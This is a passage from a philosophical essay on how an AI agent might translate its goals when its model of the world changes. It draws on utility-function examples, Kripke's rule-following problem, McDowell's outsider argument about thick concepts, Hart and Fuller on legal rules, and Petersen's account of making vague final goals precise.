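| 99 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.45 | 8.55 |

The U∘φ agent is indifferent between 90 and 99, so it would give up nothing to move from one to the other. Both smooth agents go to 99, and the backwards agent goes to 90. The U∘φ agent and the smooth agents also respond differently to risk. Suppose each can stay at 89 or toss a coin for 80 or 90. The U∘φ agent takes the toss because it values the toss at 8.5 and position 89 at only 8, whereas the smooth agents stay at 89.

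The two smooth agents always prefer the same actions, because adding the same constant to every utility does not change which action has the highest expected utility. The averaging requirement therefore rules out x/10 but still allows the behaviour x/10 leads to. It also allows the backwards rule, because it gives only ten equations for a hundred unknown utilities.

One reply to Colthurst is that U∘φ need not jump from one block to the next, because de Blanc's φ can divide a new state between several old ones. If φ assigned position 37 to old position 3 with probability 0.75 and to old position 4 with probability 0.25, its utility would be 3.25. This is correct, and a suitable φ could make utility rise steadily from 0 at one end of the line to 9 at the other. But de Blanc chooses φ by how well the models predict each other, so whether utility rose smoothly or in steps would have nothing to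 do with whether the agent had any reason to prefer position 99 to position 90.

### What rationality requires

Decision theorists have studied what rationality alone demands of an agent whose concepts change. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theorem to agents who start to draw finer distinctions or become aware of new possibilities. The only rule his axioms imply for utilities is that outcomes that survive the change keep their relative utilities. The agent may only multiply those utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each.

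Dietrich notes that the rule is vacuous when no outcome survives. None survives on Colthurst's line, where every old position has split into ten, so an agent could adopt any of the four rules in the table without violating this one.

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) impose a stronger condition, which resembles Colthurst's averaging. In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds and the baker realizes he wants the rind, so "divide the orange" turns out to cover some very different divisions.

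Suppose an agent splits an option A into two more specific options, with utilities u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability of the first given A. London and Mohseni require that

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where U₀(A) is the option's utility before the split and E is the agent's expectation, formed in advance, of how her reflection will turn out. If the arborist gives dividing the orange a utility of 5, she may discover that getting the seeds is worth 9 and getting the rind is worth 1, with each equally likely. But she may not expect in advance that reflection will make dividing the orange look better overall, because in that case she should already value it more highly.

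London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining her options before she acts. The arborist, for example, gains because she can now ask for the seeds. But those conditions do not determine that the seeds are worth 9 and the rind 1. In their model, these values are possible results of reflection, and the agent has to assign probabilities to them before the mathematics begins.

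### Preferences about utility functions

Colthurst proposed giving the agent a prior over utility functions, which ranks every possible utility function by how plausible it is before the agent looks at its old goal. The agent then adopts the highest-ranked function that meets the averaging requirement. The prior expresses the agent's meta-preferences, or its preferences about which utility function to have. Colthurst's examples were smoothness, symmetry and simplicity.

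Smoothness means states the agent can easily move between should have similar utilities. One way to measure roughness is to square the change in utility at each step along the line and add the results. By this measure (x − 4.5)/10 scores 0.99, U∘φ scores 9 and the backwards rule scores about 33, so choosing the smoothest of the three gives the sensible rule.

If the agent could swap some states for others without changing how its actions work, then by symmetry those states should have the same utility. For example, an agent that did nothing but chemistry could swap carbon-14 for ordinary carbon almost perfectly, so it should count diamonds made of either. But carbon-14 slowly decays, so the swap is not exact, and somebody has to decide whether it is close enough. Another criterion, simplicity, favours utility functions that a short, fast computer program can calculate.

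None of these meta-preferences refers to what a particular goal is for, and the corridor shows how this can go wrong. Putting all the utility at the right end gives a roughness of 1, because utility changes only once. Putting it in the fourth position gives a roughness of 2, because utility rises on one side and falls on the other. Choosing the smoother option therefore sends the lamp-holder to the right end for a reason unrelated to lamps or painters.

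Colthurst did not think mathematics could supply good meta-preferences. He imagined a robot that is cautious about a resource X, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. If it later discovers a new resource, Y, its old utility function won't make it cautious about Y too. Only its meta-preferences, or something it learns about exchanging X for Y, can do that. Colthurst thought there was no predetermined right answer about how cautious the robot should be, and that its designer was responsible for giving it meta-preferences that are good in every sense, including the moral one.

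### When the goal's object does not exist

In these examples, the thing the agent wanted still exists. Wentworth's online essay *The Pointers Problem* considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they were. If there are no ghosts, her wish refers to something that exists only in her model of the world, so there is no ghost's happiness for her to improve.

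She could simply drop the wish. A commenter on the essay therefore proposed a harder case, in which a belief system justifies almost everything by whether it pleases the ancestors. Imagine a family that leaves food at a shrine, tends its graves, keeps its promises and refuses to speak to the neighbours because of an old feud, all for the ancestors' sake. Then it stops believing that the dead are still around to be pleased. The commenter listed four ways in which people might respond:

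- They could give up everything they valued for the ancestors' sake and keep only what they valued independently. The family would abandon all four practices.
- They could go on valuing all the same things, but no longer because of the ancestors. The family would still leave food at the shrine.
- They could adopt a more abstract idea of pleasing the ancestors, such as doing what they would have wanted. The practices would continue, but the family might start to argue about what a great-grandmother would have thought of a new situation.
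- They could keep most of their values and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted. The family might tend the graves and keep its promises, but make peace with the neighbours.

De Blanc's algorithm could produce yet another answer. Suppose the family used to believe that contented ancestors send good harvests. A φ that matches the two models' predictions will tend to pair new states in which the harvest is good with old states in which the ancestors are content, so the family would end up devoted to farming.

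Another participant in the discussion thought there is probably a general method for finding correspondences between models, and that in cases like this it would report an error instead of returning a wrong answer. He granted that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

A contributor to the online discussion *which values are stable under ontology* doubts that things people value often turn out not to exist. If people can reason about something and have discovered facts about it, they can usually repair a faulty definition. After Bertrand Russell showed that the early theory of sets was contradictory, mathematicians kept sets and changed the axioms. But they produced several replacement theories, which disagree about whether there is a set of everything. Someone whose goal concerned sets would still have sets to care about, but would have to choose which theory to translate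 the goal into.

### Plus and quus

An argument that Saul Kripke published in 1982, as an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein, seems to show that every goal leaves its translation open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with the example of someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the sceptic is right, she should answer 5 to use the word as she always has.

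The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to find anything in her past that refutes it. Her earlier answers fit both functions. If she says she was following a general rule, the sceptic can reinterpret its words. Her habits don't settle the matter either, because they are finite and include mistakes.

The same argument applies to goals. Whatever goal an agent has pursued so far, some quus-like goal fits its record equally well but calls for different actions later. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) similarly claims that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, including valid ones that people would disapprove of. Its example is a machine that has to maximize the paperclips in its collection and decides to steal some. This is arguably a different problem, because the machine's goal is not in doubt and it has merely found an unwelcome way to achieve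 it.

If Kripke's argument establishes the first premise, it proves too much, because it would also apply to the temperature-controlling agent and to any agent whose ontology hasn't changed. An ontological crisis would then present an agent with no new choice, so there would be no reason to use one as a test.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested a reply to Kripke that is easy to apply to goals. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that the right interpretation of what someone means is the most natural one that fits the facts. Adding is more natural than "quadding" because it treats large numbers the same way as small ones, whereas quadding does something different once the numbers get big, which makes it "worse by a disjunction", in Lewis's phrase.

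The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which interpretation is most natural. The second objection seems less damaging for goals than for words, because a speaker normally knows what she means, while an agent in an ontological crisis may not know what its goal now requires.

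If Lewis is right, naturalness rules out quus and its relatives, and probably the backwards rule on Colthurst's line. It does not help in the corridor, because "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are both natural descriptions without hidden exceptions. The ancestor-worshipping family also has several natural ways to go on. The test needs cases like these, in which more than one translation is a serious candidate.

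### Evaluation or inductive bias?

Any program that learns from examples needs something like Colthurst's prior. Infinitely many curves pass through a finite set of points, and a curve-fitting program picks one because its builders made it favour, say, smooth curves. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias, and nobody supposes that the program cares about smoothness. Colthurst's method looks much the same, with utilities in place of measurements. De Blanc raised the possibility of posing the whole problem this way, with a single model in which the programmer gives utilities to some states and the agent generalizes to the rest.

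Further measurements can show that a curve is wrong, but as Armstrong pointed out, experiments don't correct a bad extension of a value. If a bias toward smoothness sends the lamp-holder to the fifth position, its sensors will never show that it is in the wrong place, and it will keep pursuing that position. The bias has then settled the choice, as an evaluation would. But a coin toss could also have settled it, so settling the choice isn't enough to make the bias an evaluation.

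An evaluative stance requires that considerations count for or against something. Smoothness doesn't work this way in the lamp-holder, because the painter's need for light can't outweigh it. A designer could add a rule relaxing smoothness in certain cases, but the agent would then need a way to recognize them. Colthurst joked about where this leads. Evolution gave him a liking for sugar and a fear of spiders, and he says he knows perfectly well how to translate them into the language of quantum wave functions, but his "meta-meta-preferences" keep telling him that the translation is wrong.

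Kripke's sceptic uses the same regress when he asks how to interpret each new rule for interpreting a rule. People must eventually extend a goal without consulting a further rule, and some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that understanding never required interpretation. A tie-breaker can therefore be an evaluation even if the agent has no further rule to justify it.

On the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg's account, to mean something by a word is to be disposed to apply it in certain ways and to consider those applications appropriate, which a person can do without having any rule in mind. By analogy, an observer might look for signs that the agent considers its tie-breaker's results appropriate to the goal, and doesn't just produce them. The tie-breaker would then be part of an evaluative stance rather than a mere bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection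 that a pattern of such attitudes still fits more than one interpretation. This is a serious problem for a theory of what words mean, but less serious here, because an observer may be able to tell that an agent values something without being able to say exactly what.

Experiments with language models give some reason not to treat a helpful bias as a grasp of the task. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to these models, whose training is always finite. The models they examined were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also examined six ways of building in a helpful bias. Many extended the range of sums the models could do, some by a lot, but none eliminated the collapse. People who understand addition also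 make mistakes in long sums, but Barman and colleagues argue that such errors should increase gradually, whereas these models fail abruptly.

### Whose valuing is it?

Suppose a designer gives a robot a preference for smoothness because he thinks that getting nearly to the end of the line is nearly as good as getting there. He has judged what matters about the goal, and his judgment covers cases he never thought of individually. The robot makes no such judgment if it merely applies the preference, so if it translates its goal well, its success is evidence about the designer.

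But people didn't choose their own tie-breakers either. Evolution supplied some, and parents and teachers supplied many others. Upbringing is a better comparison to a robot's design than evolution is, because evolution has no values, whereas parents and designers do, and one could argue that the values they instill still belong to them. Parents who raise a child to care about fairness know what they are doing and have their own reasons for it, but the adult's concern for fairness is still her own. She can apply it to cases her parents never considered and decide that they were wrong about some of the cases they did consider.

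So a designed tie-breaker could express the agent's own values, but only if the agent can do something comparable with it. The commenter who proposed the ancestor case similarly argued that nobody should impose a solution on an agent from outside, because how to carry its values into a new ontology depends partly on its own preferences. He was discussing how an AI should treat human values. For an AI's own goal, his principle applies only if the AI has preferences of the relevant kind, which is what the test is meant to determine.

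### What is left of the premise

The first premise does not hold for all ontological crises, since the temperature-controlling agent has only one serious translation. The test can use only crises for which the premise holds, including those in which two descriptions thought to fit the same state turn out to describe different ones, one old state turns out to contain many, or the goal's object does not exist.

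The word "goal" in the premise is also ambiguous. The lamp-holder's old utility function leaves two translations open, but its owner can easily choose between them because she knows about the painter. If the goal includes the reason for having it, then the old goal already determined which translation was right. The premise should therefore say that the old utility function, together with both models, leaves more than one serious translation open. An agent that then chooses well has used something besides the function and the models, which may be a tie-breaker that happened to suit the case or an understanding of what the goal was for.

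An observer setting up the test must also decide which rival translations to take seriously. This requires some idea of why anyone would want the goal, even if the agent turns out to have no such idea.

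## Does extending a goal to new cases require grasping its point?

The lamp-holder's owner knows where it should stand in the longer corridor because she knows about the painter. The second premise of the test generalizes from cases like hers to the claim that an agent can extend a goal non-arbitrarily, to cases the old goal left open, only if it grasps the goal's point. Philosophers have argued over a very similar claim about words. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell doubted that someone who made no attempt to understand why a community hates cruelty could work out which new cases its members would call cruel.

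### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers mostly discuss McDowell's argument in connection with thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that concepts such as cruel, tactful and selfish somehow combine evaluation with description. Someone who calls an act selfish is normally criticizing it, but a bad act counts as selfish only if the agent puts himself ahead of other people. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, involve little or no description.

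McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments mainly express attitudes such as approval, instead of stating beliefs that could be true. He took non-cognitivists to think that using a value word involves two separate things. The speaker detects a feature that is there anyway, whatever anyone feels about it, and also has an attitude towards it. Someone who calls an act cruel might be detecting the deliberate infliction of pain and disapproving of it. McDowell argued roughly as follows:

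1. If every value word comes apart in this way, then the feature alone determines what the word applies to.
2. An outsider who learned to detect the feature could therefore predict how a community would use the word in new cases, without even trying to make sense of its attitude.
3. It is not plausible that an outsider could always do this.
4. So some value words probably don't come apart into a feature and an attitude.

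Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples philosophers have used to show why the outsider might fail. Margaret Little observes that one can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. She thinks nobody can say what these acts have in common, or why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder. An outsider with a long list of kind acts could keep meeting new facts that reverse the verdict he expected.

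McDowell suggested that there may be no feature for the outsider to detect. The philosopher Simon Blackburn called this idea shapelessness. A value concept is shapeless if the things that fall under it have no real similarity that one can describe in non-evaluative terms. Cruel acts, for example, need not have anything in common besides being cruel.

Most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. McDowell pointed out that this guarantees only some non-evaluative difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel. The difference may be a new one each time, so cruel acts need not share any non-evaluative feature.

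The weaker version of shapelessness is that no non-evaluative similarity among cruel acts is part of what "cruel" means. The stronger version is that cruel acts share no such similarity at all, not even one that people would have to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. An argument against mechanical procedures needs the stronger version. If cruel acts did share a hidden similarity, a designer who found it could build it into a translation rule, and an agent could follow the rule without any idea of what is wrong with cruelty.

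McDowell also had to explain how people can use a shapeless word consistently. If cruel acts have nothing else in common, calling them all cruel might just be venting feelings. He answered with Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, which is also the source of the plus and quus problem. Croom defends this part of the argument in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. He argues that people learn rules through training in a shared practice, until they have a knack for applying them as others do, rather than by grasping something that fixes every application in advance. If so, a moral sensibility can be part of that knack.

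This defence may prove too much. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, points out that if past use never determines future use, the outsider could misapply "cruel" even if all cruel acts shared a non-evaluative feature. His failure would then not be evidence that they lack one. Like the argument of Kripke's sceptic, this defence applies to every word, so it cannot show that extending "cruel" requires something that extending "plus" does not.

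### A truck in the park

Judges have to extend words to new cases. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases surrounded by a fringe of debatable ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, so the rule excludes it. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the fringe, where a judge cannot deduce the answer from the rule and has to consider what the rule is for. Hart added that the aims guiding a judge need not be moral. A judge who serves a tyrant might decide such cases by considering what will keep the tyrant in power.

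Fuller replied that purpose matters in the core as well. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a clear case of a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule excludes it. Fuller thought that judges who apply the rule to an ordinary car only seem to ignore its purpose. Whether the rule is there to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a walk, an ordinary car is a problem, so nobody has to ask which purpose the rule serves.

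Another of his examples is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a late train nods off at three in the morning, sitting upright. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, but the rule was presumably aimed at people like the man with the pillow.

If Hart is right, an agent in an ontological crisis can carry over the settled part of its goal mechanically and needs to know the goal's purpose only for borderline cases. If Fuller is right, a new ontology could upset even the cases that the old utility function seemed to settle, by revealing a fact like the pedestal. But Fuller's examples don't show that following a rule requires considering its purpose. A robot that towed away the memorial would be following the rule, though stupidly, and some towns might prefer officials who follow a rule's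 exact wording because such officials are easier to predict.

The second premise concerns only the cases that the old goal left open. Hart and Fuller agreed that a sensible judge considers purposes in such cases, so the premise doesn't depend on who won their argument.

### Patterns a learner can find

In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness from the way people learn words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts cruel, then applies the word correctly to acts that nobody has discussed with her. If cruel acts had nothing in common for her to pick up on, her success would be inexplicable. They conclude that she must be responding to a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words.

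She learns about an act from what she sees and hears and from what people tell her. If she can tell cruel acts from others on that basis, her verdicts must be systematically related to the non-evaluative facts available to her, even if we describe her as picking up on cruelty itself.

Blomberg reports that Jonathan Dancy gives a different answer, based on connectionist models, which learn by adjusting the links in a network of simple units. Dancy thinks these models show that it is possible for a learner to master a shapeless concept. A network can classify a new example by its overall resemblance to many earlier ones, even if no single feature is common to them all. The disagreement may only be about what counts as a pattern. The trained network still computes a definite function from its inputs to its classifications, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that this function is the pattern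 they meant.

Either way, the argument counts against a strong reading of the second premise. If a finite learner can extend "cruel" correctly, some finite procedure produces the right verdicts. A designer could in principle copy that procedure into a machine, which could carry it out step by step without any view of what is wrong with cruelty.

But even if such a procedure exists, no one may be able to write it down. The obvious way to get one is to train a machine on the verdicts of people who already understand cruelty, and then its success is largely evidence about their understanding. The procedure also needs its inputs in a particular form. If it takes descriptions of people and dogs, and the agent's new ontology contains only particles, the procedure will need translating too.

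### Words that need help from context

Väyrynen doubts that the outsider's difficulty has much to do with evaluation. He argues that nobody can say what all painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative word. Philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in other terms. Biologists classify parts of the body partly by their role in development, and a part may keep its role even when the genes behind it change, so there may be no way to pick out the same parts in molecular terms. Someone who lacks any of these concepts will have trouble extending the word to new cases. That shows at most that the concept can't be replaced with others, not that it is evaluative.

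Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, gives a more specific explanation for words whose standards vary with context. Someone may count as tall in a conversation about ballerinas but not in one about basketball players. "Selfish" is similar. Suppose an act gives the agent s units of happiness when he could have given other people a larger amount, o. The meaning of "selfish" makes o − s the measure of how selfish the act is, and the act counts as selfish if

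o − s > θ

where θ is a threshold that the meaning of the word leaves open. Taking ten units when others could have had 20 is more selfish than taking ten when they could have had 11. It is exactly as selfish as taking five when they could have had 15. But whether any of these acts counts as selfish depends on θ. Moral standards may set the threshold in one conversation and social convention in another, and a psychologist running an experiment may simply stipulate it.

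The meanings of some words don't settle even what measure to use. One day might bring hours of mild pain and another a few short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on the weights given to duration and intensity, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't specify them. Calling someone courageous similarly involves weighing the danger, the value of the goal and the person's fear. Speakers often use their values to choose the weights, but Väyrynen sees nothing in the word's meaning that requires them to.

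Väyrynen makes a good case that an open-ended word need not be evaluative, but his account does less to undermine the idea that extending a word takes some grasp of what the classification is for. People set the threshold for "tall" differently when choosing dancers and when choosing basketball players because their purposes differ. An agent in an ontological crisis also has to set thresholds, and if it doesn't know why anyone would draw the distinction, it has no reason to put the line in one place rather than another. Once someone has fixed the threshold θ, however, anyone who can measure happiness can apply the word mechanically.

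### What the argument assumes, and what its defenders accept

Blomberg thinks McDowell's argument assumes too much about its opponents. He calls the outsider Theo and reconstructs the argument from four assumptions:

- Some moral concepts genuinely classify things, and people who use them are not just venting their feelings.
- If non-cognitivism is true, a concept can do this only by picking out a natural kind, roughly the sort of kind that could figure in a scientific account of the world.
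- If a concept picks out a natural kind, Theo could in principle learn what it applies to.
- There is at least one genuine moral concept that Theo could not master in this way.

Together they imply that non-cognitivism is false. But A. J. Ayer, an early non-cognitivist, held that moral words don't express genuine concepts. R. M. Hare thought that Theo could master any of them. Blackburn and Allan Gibbard deny that a concept must pick out a natural kind for people to apply it consistently. For Blackburn, consistency in ethics means that we should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. Blomberg concludes that the argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often. Croom objects that Blomberg ignores an essential part of the argument about rules.

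The test needs only the claim about Theo, not a refutation of non-cognitivism. Blackburn accepts that Theo could not master some concepts, such as "funny", "gross" and "divine", but he thinks that "courageous" and "cruel" do have a non-evaluative shape. Blomberg describes the disagreement about what Theo could learn as a stand-off between intuitions. He puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare must show that Theo could master every thick concept, whereas McDowell needs only one exception. But the second premise is a claim about every goal that leaves a choice open, so its defender needs far more than one exception.

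Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows how much one has to accept to go beyond more modest explanations of the outsider's failure. "Tactful" might mean something like "good because of certain features that have to do with other people's feelings", without specifying which ones. A complete list of the features would exist, but an outsider would be very unlikely to find it without making the insiders' evaluations. A defender who claims that an outsider could not find it even in principle has to deny that the list exists. Whether an act is tactful would then depend on evaluating each case, in a way that nobody could specify in advance.

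Such a defender has to accept holism, which means that a feature that makes one act tactful can make another tactless. Slipping quietly out of a conversation can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually rude, but it may be tactful if it saves them from an embarrassing mistake. The defender also has to accept particularism, the view that there are no true and useful general principles about what makes an act tactful. Roberts says there is no knockdown argument for or against shapelessness.

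These commitments would rule out a general translation rule for a goal such as tact. The goal could still have a utility function in the mathematical sense, because Roberts's view allows that two worlds alike in every non-evaluative respect contain the same amount of tact. But a programmer could specify the function only by evaluating the possible worlds one at a time.

The modest explanation is easier to believe, and it is enough for the weaker version of the test. If there is a list of features that make an act tactful, but it is very hard to find without making evaluative judgments, then an agent that extends the goal well to new cases has probably either grasped the goal's point or received the list from someone who did.

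### Grasping a point without sharing it

McDowell doubted that an outsider could predict how a community will apply an evaluative concept to new cases without trying to make sense of the community's admiration. Hare thought he could refute McDowell's followers by imagining a "hard-bitten person" who can recognize the qualities people call kind but doesn't value them. This person correctly predicts that others will also call someone with slightly different qualities kind. As Blomberg explains, the example doesn't refute McDowell, who accepted that the outsider need not share the community's admiration. Williams likewise held that an insightful observer can anticipate how people will use a concept without sharing their values, as long as he grasps its evaluative point in imagination.

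Croom discusses Gibbard's imaginary tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" if it involves killing an outsider in the face of danger, and glory in such acts. Suppose an anthropologist has to predict whether the Kumi will call it gopa to sneak into a rival village at night and poison the well. The poisoner kills outsiders and risks his life, so the act resembles past cases of gopa. But if she understands that the Kumi admire facing an enemy who can fight back, she will predict that they won't. She uses the point of the concept to extend it, much as the executor did with the dead man's wishes, even though everything it applies to horrifies her.

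Blomberg complains that nobody has explained what this imaginative grasp is, if it is neither accepting the evaluation nor having a non-evaluative equivalent for the word. One possibility is that the anthropologist knows what the Kumi would count for and against an act, although she doesn't count those things for or against it herself. She then uses a description of the Kumi and how they reason in place of a description of gopa acts. Her method depends on some people actually having the outlook. McDowell similarly suggested that one might have to master a value word before one could learn a neutral substitute for it.

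Even if McDowell's argument is correct, it therefore shows only that extending some concepts requires grasping their point. It does not support the test's third premise, that grasping a point requires holding an evaluative stance.

### Diamonds, paperclips and flourishing

McDowell's example was a word for a moral virtue, but writers usually give imaginary maximizers a different kind of goal, such as diamond, which is a natural kind. People find out what belongs to a natural kind by investigating its structure, as they did with water, and they normally don't need to know what anyone wants it for. Diamond made of carbon-14 is a harder case. After the discovery of isotopes, chemists came to define elements by the number of protons, which accounts for nearly all of an atom's chemical behaviour, and on this definition it is still diamond. An agent could reach the same classification by looking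 for the one that best explains how materials behave, without appealing to a function or a value.

Yudkowsky could reply that the chemists settled how to classify carbon, not what the agent should want. Someone who wanted diamonds for a necklace would have good reason to leave out the radioactive ones. A single name also doesn't always refer to a single kind. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and an agent whose goal is to collect jade might need to know whether the collection was for a sculptor or a geologist.

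A paperclip is an artefact, and one has to know its function to extend the concept to new cases. Suppose an agent with a new model of physics learns to make loops of wire a few atoms across, shaped exactly like paperclips. They aren't paperclips in the ordinary sense, because they cannot hold sheets of paper together. A plastic clip of an unfamiliar shape may well be one. Väyrynen mentions "car" and "knife" as words that similarly reflect human interests. But the agent can apply the concept without caring whether anyone's papers stay together. It can test whether an object holds ten sheets together when someone shakes them, and a designer could fix that test in advance.

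Holding paper also can't be the point of a paperclip maximizer's goal, because the maximizer is supposed to keep making paperclips long after there is any paper left to hold. Suppose it has to decide whether a clip that lasts for a second is worth as much as one that lasts for a century. An office manager would know immediately. The maximizer may know precisely what a paperclip is and still have no reason to choose either answer, because it has no reason for wanting paperclips.

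Flourishing is the closest of the three to McDowell's examples. An agent whose goal is for people to flourish might have an old model that recognizes flourishing by contentment, good health and a belief that one has close friends. Its new model describes people's brains and surroundings in much more detail, and from it the agent learns that some of these people have real friends, while others take a drug that makes them believe they do. The old utility function gave both groups the same score because the old model did not distinguish them. Knowing that function therefore won't help the agent decide whether the second group is flourishing. It has to consider what is good for a person.

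A hedonist thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, so he would say that flourishing can be described in simple non-evaluative terms after all. If he is right, a machine could in principle measure it. But whether pleasure is all that matters is an evaluative question, and a designer who programmed a machine to maximize pleasure would have answered it for the machine. The agent could also settle the case of the drug as the anthropologist would, by working out what a particular community cares about and predicting its verdict. Extending the goal of flourishing therefore requires grasping somebody's values, but not necessarily the agent's own.

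## Is making a vague final goal precise a way of reasoning about what matters?

The paperclip maximizer could not choose between clips that last a second and clips that last a century, because it had no reason for wanting paperclips. A person with an unclear aim is rarely stuck in this way. Someone who wants a good retirement can think about what it would involve, and by the time she settles on a cottage near her sister, she has usually learned something about what she wants. If an agent in an ontological crisis has to think in the same way, that would support the second premise without relying on a claim about what words mean.

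### Do staples count?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by pointing out that the goal of maximizing paperclips doesn't specify what counts as a paperclip. He asks whether staples or C-clamps count, and whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it would snap when used. He asks the same about simulated clips with the same structure as real ones, and about clips that look like ordinary ones but could never hold paper because the maximizer is turning all the paper, and all the people, into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximizer is much less dangerous.

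A programmer could answer some of these questions in advance, but others would remain. Showing the machine a paperclip and telling it to make similar things would not help, because an object can be similar in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Petersen concludes that a machine with even a slightly abstract goal will have to learn what its goal is.

A maximizer can face the question about staples without an ontological crisis, but it could not have asked about clips 20 nanometres long if its model contained only visible objects.

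### Hume's dilemma

The maximizer can learn better means to its goal in a straightforward way, because it judges each means by the number of paperclips that result. If it mines ore to get wire, and mining stops producing more paperclips, it can try something else. It is harder to see how it could judge its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

If the maximizer revises that goal for a reason, the goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and meeting that standard had been its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the maximizer has not learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma because it underlies David Hume's view that beliefs can change what people want only if those people already have another goal for the beliefs to serve.

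*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) restates the dilemma in terms of machine learning. A machine learns by reducing an error, the distance between how things are and how they should be, so any machine that can learn already has a target. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, came to value its queen above its knights because keeping the queen usually helps it win, though it would still sacrifice the queen for a checkmate. It could not discover in the same way that winning was the wrong goal, because it measures its errors against winning.

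Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asking him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched had never had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only the goal of making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He concedes that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending.

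The dilemma is a serious problem for the second premise. An agent needs a standard to choose a translation non-arbitrarily, and the old utility function can't provide one because it left the choice open. If the standard is a deeper goal, the agent is only looking for the best means to that goal, which any maximizer does. The premise holds only if an agent can revise a final goal for a reason that is not just another goal.

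### Filling in an abstract end

Some philosophers think people reason about what matters by making vague goals precise all the time. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins wrote the key papers on this view, called specificationism, and Henry Richardson later defended it at length. In Elijah Millgram's summary, which Petersen quotes, some practical reasoning consists in "filling in overly abstract ends" to make them more concrete. For example, when a woman planning her retirement decides that living near her sister would count as a good one, she is partly deciding what to aim at. When she looks for a bus into town, she is only looking for a means, because she already knows what counts as being in town.

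Petersen's example is Scrooge, who begins *A Christmas Carol* devoted to money and ends it devoted to good cheer. One could say that he acquired a better final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it. But Aristotle said that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. When an end is this vague, Petersen sees no sharp line between finding a means to the end and working out what the end is.

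Specificationism still needs a standard for judging some ways of making a vague goal precise as better than others. Petersen (2016) proposes overall coherence, which he considers substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. An agent seeks coherence by adjusting its beliefs and goals so that they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. If its goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, it has to change something. If the agent believes that a material does not exist, it cannot coherently aim to make clips from that material.

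By this standard, the family that stopped believing in its ancestors has a reason to keep its promises, because it still wants others to trust it, but it has no reason to continue the feud with its neighbours.

Coherence can also count against a goal that no particular fact rules out. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street worked out how such a person would live, using a character called Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen finds her plans clearly incoherent, and one can see this without attributing any further goal to her.

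But coherence alone doesn't settle much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. Both translations of the corridor goal are coherent too. The lamp-holder has a reason to stop at the fourth position only if stopping there fits with other beliefs and aims it has, such as ones about the painter. A maximizer that wants only paperclips has very little to help it decide whether short-lived clips count.

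### Two versions of Petersen's answer

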